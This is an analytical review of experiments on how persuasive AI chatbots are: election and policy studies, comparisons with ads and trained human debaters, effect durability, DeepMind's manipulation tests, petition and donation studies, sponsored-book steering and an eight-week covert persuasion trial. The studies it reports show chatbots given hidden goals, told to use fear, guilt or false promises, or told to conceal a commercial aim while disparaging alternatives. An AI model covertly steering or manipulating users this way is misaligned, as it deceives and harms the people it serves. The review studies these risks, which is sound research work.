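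More persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. However, false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The other study, in *Nature*, tested whether a chatbot could change opinions of candidates in real elections. Its 2,306 American participants rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then talked for about six minutes to an AI that argued for one of them. People who already favoured that candidate hardly moved. Among those who favoured the other, the average shift was 2.3 points for one candidate's voters and 3.9 for the other's. Science in Poland quotes a researcher as saying that Trump voters moved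 more, but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters did. The article also reports shifts of roughly 10 points among a candidate's opponents in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

These are changes in how people rated candidates, but few people changed how they planned to vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and such disclosure can weaken persuasion considerably.

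Part of the effect lasted in both studies. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift in the election study remained when researchers contacted people again.

### Campaign advertisements as a benchmark

A shift of 2 or 3 points is hard to judge without knowing what campaigns already achieve. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from video advertisements. That comparison relied on earlier studies of advertisements, which had different participants and methods.

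A better approach is to randomly assign some people in the same experiment to watch an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did this for one of two issues. Its two experiments had 19,145 American participants and tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first experiment, some people watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their residents. Others talked to an AI that argued the same thing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

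| Issue | Advertisement | AI chat |
|---|---|---|
| Lower university fees for illegal immigrants | +13.5 | +20.3 |
| Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | +5.9 (borrowed from an earlier study) | +13.6 |

The figures are changes in the percentage of people who took the position argued for, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale. A slight shift from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counts as a full conversion.

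The immigration result is good evidence that a chat changes more minds than one viewing of this advertisement. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because it relies on an estimate from an earlier experiment, after a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the advertisement's estimated effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. Without that adjustment, AI's lead would shrink from 7.7 points to 3.9.

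Even the direct comparison is between a video of at most a minute and a conversation in which the AI typically wrote about 600 words. It measures the effect per person reached, but a campaign would also need to know the cost of reaching each person and how many would agree to chat.

The second experiment compared newer models and did not include an advertisement. Averaged across issues and positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The intervals around these averages overlap heavily because effects varied widely between issues and positions. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude's effect (16.7 points) was clearly larger than Grok's (10.7), but its difference from GPT-5's (14.5) could easily be due to chance.

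### AI against trained human persuaders

An advertisement cannot answer a person's objections, so comparing AI with people who can is a fairer test of its skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which shares several authors with the *Science* study, describes three experiments that do this, and a fourth on charitable donations. In those three, 4,055 participants held 16,088 conversations about ten British policy positions.

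| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
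| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 online workers, who held 9,475 conversations over four rounds. The researchers invited about the top tenth to face the AI. Some had probably been lucky, but the main experiment used new conversations, so luck in the tournament could not inflate their results. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best.

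All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned up to about £15 per conversation, in proportion to how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The debaters averaged £8.50 per conversation before coaching and £10 after it. Poor motivation is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

The analysis extends the earlier regression, because the same people appear in many conversations:

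$$Y_{ijk} = a + b_g + cX_{ik} + d_k + hA_{ik} + u_j + v_i + e_{ijk}.$$

Here participant $i$ discusses issue $k$ with persuader $j$. The term $b_g$ is the effect of the persuader's group compared with the control group, $d_k$ allows for differences between issues, and $A_{ik}$ counts the participant's earlier conversations. The term $u_j$ allows some persuaders to be more effective than others, and $v_i$ allows some participants to be easier to persuade. Without $u_j$, the analysis would treat 1,030 conversations by 56 debaters as 1,030 independent tests of debating skill. Persuaders within a group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

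The researchers also looked for individuals who were more persuasive than the AI. The highest of the 318 individual estimates was 9.9 points, well below the AI's 13.9 in the first two experiments. But debaters held only about 18 conversations each on average in the first experiment, so the method pulls each estimate strongly towards the group's average and could hide an exceptional debater. Without that adjustment, three people appeared significantly better than the AI, but chance would produce about 16 such results if all 318 were equal to it. The results are good evidence that people more persuasive than the AI are rare, but weaker evidence that none exist.

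Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, review which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The researchers did not randomly assign debaters to coaching, so the rise could reflect practice or differences between the debaters who came back and those who did not.

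### What the speed test supports

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write short messages and wait before sending them. Its messages averaged 55 words and took an average of 92 seconds. Its effect was the same as that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points smaller than that of the unrestricted AI (2.8 to 5.5).

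Because participants were assigned to the slower AI at random, this is strong evidence that length and speed together cause much of AI's advantage. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Testing all four combinations of long or short and fast or slow replies could show the effect of each. Telling a model to be brief may also change how it argues, and a long, instant reply may leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

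Participants still exchanged more turns with the slower AI (6.4 on average) than with the coached debaters (4.7). Multiplying by the average message length gives roughly 350 words from the AI and 280 from a debater, so the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per word. The interface also stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with prepared answers might narrow the gap.

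The researchers propose that AI is more persuasive than humans because it supplies more information. As evidence, they plot the average number of checkable claims per conversation against the average effect for 13 types of persuader, including several AI models. The number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in effects. After adjusting for it, they find no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

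This is weaker evidence for the explanation than the speed test is for the role of length and speed, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. Conversations with more claims also had longer messages, faster replies and often a different persuader. Any of these could increase persuasion and make claims look effective. The researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but this rules out only one alternative.

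Correlations across individual conversations have a further problem, because a persuader responds to the person being persuaded. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 4,790 chats for ten persuasion techniques. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, were most strongly associated with attitude change. But an AI may suggest signing a petition only after someone has started to agree, in which case the attitude change led to the suggestion.

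Participants' ratings give some support to the information account. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only about half as much. Evidence from the random assignment of instructions in the 2025 *Science* study also supports this account.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the same instruction to supply information and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and the small gains for Claude and Grok could have been due to chance. The use of sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change either. The study rated how prominent evidence was rather than counting the AI's claims, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful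 that adding facts always helps. A more direct test would keep the length and speed of messages fixed and randomly vary the number of claims.

### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants in the three debating and canvassing experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 people replied. Between 5 and 10 months had passed, with a median of 10.

| | Immediately after the chat | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
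|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

AI's persuasive effect was still detectable but had shrunk by about 85%. It is unclear whether it fades more slowly than the effect of human persuasion, because the estimate for humans is compatible with anything from no lasting effect to about a quarter of the original.

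The effect probably shrank fastest at the start. If it lost 60% of its size every month, in line with the one-month result from 2025, only 1% would remain after five months. The 2026 experiments found that about 15% remained, mostly after a longer wait. Part of the change may therefore disappear within weeks while a smaller part lasts much longer. However, the two results come from different models, issues and participants, so they don't show how a single effect declines over time. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning participants to a follow-up after one week, one month or six months. Each person would answer only one follow-up, so repeated questions would not remind them of their earlier answers.

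For an election, the timing of a conversation could matter as much as its immediate effect. A 13-point change the day before a vote poses a different risk from a 2-point change that remains from a conversation the previous winter. These experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or add little each time.

### Checking for faults

When people leave after the chat but before the final rating, the groups may stop being comparable. In the first experiment with human persuaders, 5.0% of participants left at that stage, and in the second, 4.3%. In both, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. AI's lead would look too small if the people who left a human partner were those who disagreed most strongly, because those who stayed would look easier to persuade. The lead would look too large if people left because they had been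 convinced quickly and were bored.

Researchers can calculate how much difference this could make using Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee. Imagine 1,000 people in each group, of whom 970 finish with the AI and 950 with a human. The AI group's average rise is 13 points and the human group's is 8, a gap of 5. The AI group has 20 extra finishers, and nobody knows which of its members they are. In one extreme case, they are the 20 people whose ratings rose most, by an average of 70 points. Removing them lowers the group's average to

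$$\frac{970 \times 13 - 20 \times 70}{950} = 11.8$$

and the gap to 3.8. In the opposite case, they are the 20 who moved furthest the other way, by an average of −30. Removing them raises the average to 13.9 and the gap to 5.9. The true gap for people who would finish with either partner then lies between 3.8 and 5.9, apart from ordinary sampling error. The method assumes that nobody who would finish with a human would leave because they got the AI. In the actual experiments, the bounds on AI's lead stayed above zero.

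Hackenburg and colleagues used a simpler check in 2025. They assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind, used their first ratings in place of the missing final ones, and found essentially the same results. That is reassuring when only 2% to 4% of people leave, but it doesn't test the worst case, because some of those who left may have moved away from the AI's position.

Participants may also give the answer they think researchers want. A control group that chats about a neutral topic cannot remove this bias, because only the persuasive chat makes that answer obvious. Comparing AI with human persuaders removed more of it, because both groups heard an argument and researchers did not tell them who was making it. If participants were mostly trying to please researchers, telling them the chatbot's aim should have strengthened its apparent effect, but doing so halved the effect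 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

The follow-up ten months later is another check on whether participants exaggerated a change of mind to please the researchers. Anyone who did would have had little reason to repeat the exaggeration, and might not have remembered the earlier answer. This reasoning applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The 11 points that disappeared could include some exaggerated answers as well as genuine changes of mind that faded.

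Inattentive participants usually make an effect look smaller. If 10% of people ignore the chat and click at random both times, a true effect of 13 points among everyone else will appear as 11.7. One sign of inattention is a control group whose first and final ratings barely agree. Researchers can remove careless people with a short writing test, as the 2025 British experiments did, but they should do so before assigning groups. A long AI message might bore some people into failing a later test, and excluding them would leave only the most interested readers in the AI group.

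The choice of issues can distort a result that passes all these checks. If the effect varied between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over ten randomly chosen issues would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, however many people took part. With 707 issues, it would be about 0.2 points. The ten issues in the 2026 experiments were not chosen at random. The debaters picked positions they expected to argue well, which should have helped them against the AI but may also have made everyone more persuasive than on a typical issue. AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

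Researchers also tend to avoid issues on which nearly everyone agrees, because ratings close to 0 or 100 leave little room to move. That makes persuasion easier to measure, but it means the questions they choose are ones on which people are more open to argument. The subject can make a large difference. In the election experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot moved opponents by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, but by only 2 to 4 in the United States, where most voters already had firm opinions of Trump.

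## Measuring manipulation and what people do

To measure harm, experimenters have to look at how an AI changed people's minds and what those people then did, as well as how much their beliefs changed. A chatbot that moves someone's rating of a policy by 10 points may have misled them or told them something true that they hadn't considered. Costello and colleagues' chatbot changed beliefs about as much when it argued against conspiracy theories as when it argued for them.

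### What counts as manipulation

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of Google DeepMind's research, contrasts two AI models that give health advice. One offers facts that help someone make a good decision, and the other frightens them into a bad one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports the research, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject.

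They also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, which wrongs that person even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for them. A salesman who invents a deadline to sell you a pension causes process harm whether or not you buy, and outcome harm only if you buy a pension that doesn't suit you. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because its victims do not control their own behaviour. The EU's AI Act, however, bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

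Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if manipulation had to bypass reasoning completely, little besides hypnosis or subliminal advertising would qualify. Defining it as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, because they are obvious. Context also matters, since making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative.

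In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. In one of his cases, a man stands to inherit from a cousin who thinks life would be meaningless without God. The man presents the strongest arguments against God's existence, intending for his cousin to kill himself. The arguments do not impair the cousin's reasoning, so a researcher who searched the conversation for manipulative tactics would find none.

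*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses a definition of manipulation that would cover this case, because it includes covertly pursuing a goal that the other person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. But under that definition, a chatbot that hides its aim may be manipulative even if all its arguments are honest. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore count very different amounts of manipulation in the same transcripts.

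### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects or unknowns.

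The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to the AI for at least five exchanges. In one, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave the model a hidden goal but didn't tell it to use those tactics, and they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

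Afterwards, participants gave their position again. Those who had started opposed to the AI or the cards counted as changed if they switched sides. The rest counted as changed if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Everyone could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. After that, they could donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group, invest a £1 bonus in the strategy they had chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a short supply of the supplement.

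The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. The debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The quiz helps stop people from skipping the explanation, but someone can answer it correctly and still hold a belief they picked up from the AI.

The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use tactics |
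|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
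| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, both AI groups changed their beliefs clearly more often than the card group. They also signed more policy petitions and invested more bonuses, but the differences in policy donations and requests for a financial adviser could be due to chance. In health, the AI beat the cards on only one measure, switching sides, and only when instructed to use manipulative tactics. Without those instructions, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

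Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened views in finance with manipulative tactics compared with cards, but the rate of strengthened views was only 2.9 times as high.

These stand-ins are also only loosely connected to harm. Neither fund was clearly the wrong choice. If the invested bonus was equally likely to double, stay the same or halve, investing £1 would return £1.17 on average, so a participant who invested with the AI's encouragement may have made a sensible decision. A better test of outcome harm would include an option that is worse for the participant by their own standards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment closer to this, in which AI agents with hidden goals, but no instructions about which tactics to use, steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

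### What the country comparison measures

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action in health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. In policy, Americans strengthened their views and donated more often than Britons.

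But these comparisons combine the AI and card groups, so they measure how often people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much AI affected them. Suppose 20% of people in one country and 10% in another would pay for a supplement after reading cards, and AI adds 3 percentage points in both. The comparison would show a large difference between the countries even though AI's effect is the same. Researchers would need to estimate AI's effect in each country and compare the estimates.

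The tasks also differed, with Indians discussing farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and gig work, and Britons discussing private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The results are a good reason not to assume that a British finding applies in India, but they don't show that people in one country are easier to manipulate.

### Whether manipulative tactics worked

The researchers counted uses of eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false promises, social pressure and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the AI's messages when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But the AI got 49% of the people who disagreed with it to switch sides with those instructions and 46% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

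With about 500 opponents in each group, the data are compatible with the version told to manipulate persuading anywhere from 2 percentage points fewer people to 10 points more than the version with a hidden goal. The two versions also differed in more than tactics, because only the hidden-goal version was told not to deceive. In three comparisons outside policy, the version told to manipulate did significantly better. In health, it got 55% of opponents to switch, compared with 41% for the hidden-goal version. Akbulut and colleagues did not count tactics in the health or finance conversations, so they cannot tell whether using more tactics caused the difference.

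People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. As with the techniques that Chen and colleagues rated, the AI may have been responding to the person, for example by appealing to fear when someone was already resisting.

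The counts are uncertain. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set that included many borderline cases. In a small sample of the harder set, experts' agreement with the model scored 0.15 and their agreement with ordinary raters scored −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure because the same model labelled both sets of messages, but another reasonable definition of "appeal to fear" could change both figures considerably.

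Replacing human participants with simulated ones would not solve this problem, because the developer would then overestimate how often its model manipulates. When language models played the participants, the rates of manipulative messages were 64.5% and 22.3%, about twice as high as with real people.

### Whether cards are a fair comparison

The control group's cards argued for one side, so the experiments estimate the effect of a conversation relative to that of a one-sided text. This comparison helps show whether chatbots are more dangerous than leaflets. But a conversation also takes more effort, can supply more information and lets the AI answer questions, and any of these could change minds without manipulation.

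The cards also make it hard to compare topics. King reports that the AI was least effective at harmful manipulation in health, but health ranks last only after subtracting the effect of the cards, which were far more persuasive there. Before that subtraction, the AI instructed to use tactics strengthened the views of 59% of eligible participants in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance. The health cards were written as reviews from other users, while the finance cards imitated analysts' opinions. Participants also found the AI repetitive and unhelpful on health, perhaps because of its safeguards, so the cards may not fully explain the result.

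We can't determine the ranking from the raw percentages either, because some people would have changed their answer without reading anything. It would help to add one group that talks to an AI about an unrelated subject and another that talks to an AI that openly argues for the same goal using only accurate reasons. Comparing this second group with the one facing manipulative tactics would come closest to measuring the added effect of manipulation.

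### Donations and petitions

People may change their ratings to please researchers. That explanation is less plausible for actions, especially those that require giving something up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes three experiments on attitudes, then a fourth in which 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors.

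Compared with the unrelated conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person (95% interval 17p to 26p). The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). AI raised more than the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give (6 percentage points more) and partly because those who gave donated larger amounts. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in an earlier experiment. The canvassers had to type, so the result may not apply to doorstep fundraising.

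About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which allows for a small lasting advantage but rules out one close to the original 14.7 points. Fading doesn't undo the harm of a one-off payment, though, because a scam victim who becomes sceptical the next month has still lost the money.

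The earlier experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty. They recruited 14,779 British adults. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, which used newer models and other strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

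Effects on more demanding actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. The persuasive conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. This suggests that persuading people to sign a petition does not guarantee that they will put in much further effort.

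### Why opinions and actions diverge

In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, AI nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds but barely changed how many asked for an adviser, which suggests that beliefs and actions can respond differently. Hackenburg and colleagues examined this directly by comparing eight persuasion strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions of a petition but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the approaches.

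One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. For example, a group of 100 people might include 40 who support a petition but haven't signed it and 60 who oppose it. An AI that asks the supporters to sign immediately might gain 12 signatures without changing anyone's opinion. An AI that presents detailed evidence might move every opponent from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale of support. Average support would rise by 9 points, but the AI would gain no signatures because those people would still oppose the petition.

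The petition experiments fit this pattern. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it. This analysis was exploratory, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked that the result was not simply due to supporters' ratings starting near the top of the scale.

Their other main evidence is weaker. The effects on opinion and signing had a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. These results don't rule out a strong link between changing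 opinions and changing behaviour, but they do give researchers who care about behaviour a good reason to measure it.

### Steering purchases

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, avoided some of the problems with Google DeepMind's cards. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Because the books the AI promoted were picked at random, they were no better than the others on average. If people chose them much more than 20% of the time, the promotion must have been the reason.

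| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually promoted, averaged across participants. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

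The neutral and persuading chatbots had the same interface, so the gap of 34.4 percentage points between them is strong evidence that the persuasion itself changed choices. Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made no detectable difference. The persuading chatbot often disparaged other books by adding warnings to their descriptions or describing them blandly. Few of those tactics were outright lies, but many would count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition if they misrepresented the other books.

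Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled chatbot a few weeks after the unlabelled one, in a second experiment, so differences between the two samples could also have affected the comparison.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine interest in the books, created by the AI. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group it fell by only 1.2 points, which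 could be due to chance. Some people therefore valued a book less once they knew why the chatbot had recommended it, but most did not change their choice.

### From a £1 choice to larger stakes

The cash offer also suggests that participants had little at stake. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most participants preferred a dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took the money when offered $2. People are easy to steer when they hardly care which book they get, but they may resist more when choosing a mortgage.

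Bonuses have a similar problem, because participants receive the money minutes before deciding what to do with it and can't end up worse off than when they arrived. An AI that obtains 21p of a £1 bonus will not necessarily obtain £210 of someone's £1,000 savings. With larger sums, people have more reason to check claims, ask a relative or wait a day. But a real scammer can keep up the pressure for weeks and is free to lie.

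The first petition experiment gives a little evidence about how the effect changes with the amount of money at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, part of which they could donate to the organisation behind the petition. A persuasive conversation increased donations by 4.9% of the bonus across all four amounts. For the £2 and £4 bonuses, it added 12p, or about 4% of the average bonus if the two amounts were equally common. The effect persisted at the larger bonuses, but £4 is far too small to indicate what would happen with a month's wages.

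Researchers could test larger sums by giving a few hundred people bonuses of £5, £50 or £200, chosen at random, and letting them wait a day before deciding how much to donate. The donations could go to a real charity to avoid enriching a scammer. If AI obtained 20% of the smallest bonus and 2% of the largest, extrapolating from £1 would greatly exaggerate the danger to people's savings. If it obtained 20% of every bonus, that would be much more worrying. The money would still be a gift from the researchers, so the experiment could not measure how people behave when they might lose their own savings.

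## Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Researchers pay participants in survey experiments to have conversations that most people would never start. The effect of AI persuasion on a whole population therefore depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them. Kalla's eight-week field experiment, published in November 2026, measured both together.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

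In a preregistered experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot, unmodified. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
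|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion for eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, the open conversation's effect would be about 10 points, which is typical of survey experiments. The covert effect would be about 1 point. The covert effect was roughly a tenth of the open effect when measured in standard deviations, but only a twentieth on the yes-or-no question, which doesn't register changes too small to move someone from one side to the other.

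Because the open conversation was part of the same experiment, differences in participants, policies or questions can't explain the gap.

Timing may still exaggerate the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than any effect the covert chatbot had in the first few weeks. If it faded as fast as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, it would shrink from 21 points to 8 or 9 within a month, still far more than 1 point.

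Participants are harder to debrief after eight weeks of covert persuasion than after a single chat, because the arguments are scattered among answers about other things. Researchers could show each person the passages in which the chatbot argued against their view. They can't name the policy beforehand, so participants have to consent to using a chatbot that may be biased without being told on which subject.

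### How often the topic comes up

An intention-to-treat comparison includes everyone assigned to each group, so someone who used the covert chatbot only for recipes counts as much as someone who asked it about the economy every day. If the covert instructions affect only people who raise the topic, the effect per person assigned is the share who raise it multiplied by the average effect on those people. An effect of 1 percentage point per person assigned is therefore compatible with very different chatbots:

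| Share of people who raised the topic | Implied effect on each of them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 100% | 1 point |

In the top row, the covert chatbot is about as persuasive as an open conversation but rarely gets the chance to argue. In the bottom row, it argues with every user but has little effect on their views. Random assignment identifies the product of how often the chatbot argues and how persuasive it is when it does, which is the quantity needed to predict the effect of a similar chatbot on similar users. Separating the two requires chat logs that record who raised the topic.

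An audit of ordinary accounts gives a rough idea of how many users raise political topics. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a Princeton project that recruited ChatGPT users in five American states with close Senate races. According to ChatGPT's own summaries of past conversations, politics, elections or government had come up for 41% of participants before the November election and 50% of a similar group afterwards. The participants were living through an intense campaign, which may have raised these figures. One economic policy presumably comes up less often than politics in general, so the covert chatbot's effect on users who raised its topic was probably more than 2 points.

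Comparing only the people in each group who raise the topic is a better way to estimate that effect than dividing by the share exposed. The covert and unmodified chatbots should behave identically until the topic comes up, so these people should be comparable across the two groups. The comparison keeps the protection of random assignment, provided the covert chatbot doesn't steer conversations towards its topic.

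Comparing only the people who raise the topic also requires far fewer participants than averaging over everyone. If 10% of people raise it, averaging over everyone makes the effect ten times smaller, so detecting it requires about 100 times as many people as an experiment in which everyone discusses the topic. Comparing only those who raise it requires about ten times as many as that experiment.

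The estimate of the covert effect may be imprecise even with 3,160 people. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and final attitudes had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85, the 95% interval would extend about 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. That range would include both no effect and an effect about a quarter as large as the open conversation's.

### Whether surveys overstate the risk

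Kalla's conclusion that surveys probably overstate the risk is convincing for chatbots that people already use for other purposes. A forecast that applied the 21 points from the open conversation to every user would have been wrong by a factor of about 20.

The experiment is weaker evidence about covert persuasion in general, partly because it tested only one policy, and people may have firmer opinions on some policies than on others. They may also ask a chatbot about their health, their job or a purchase much more often than about economic policy, which would give a covert persuader more chances to influence them on those subjects.

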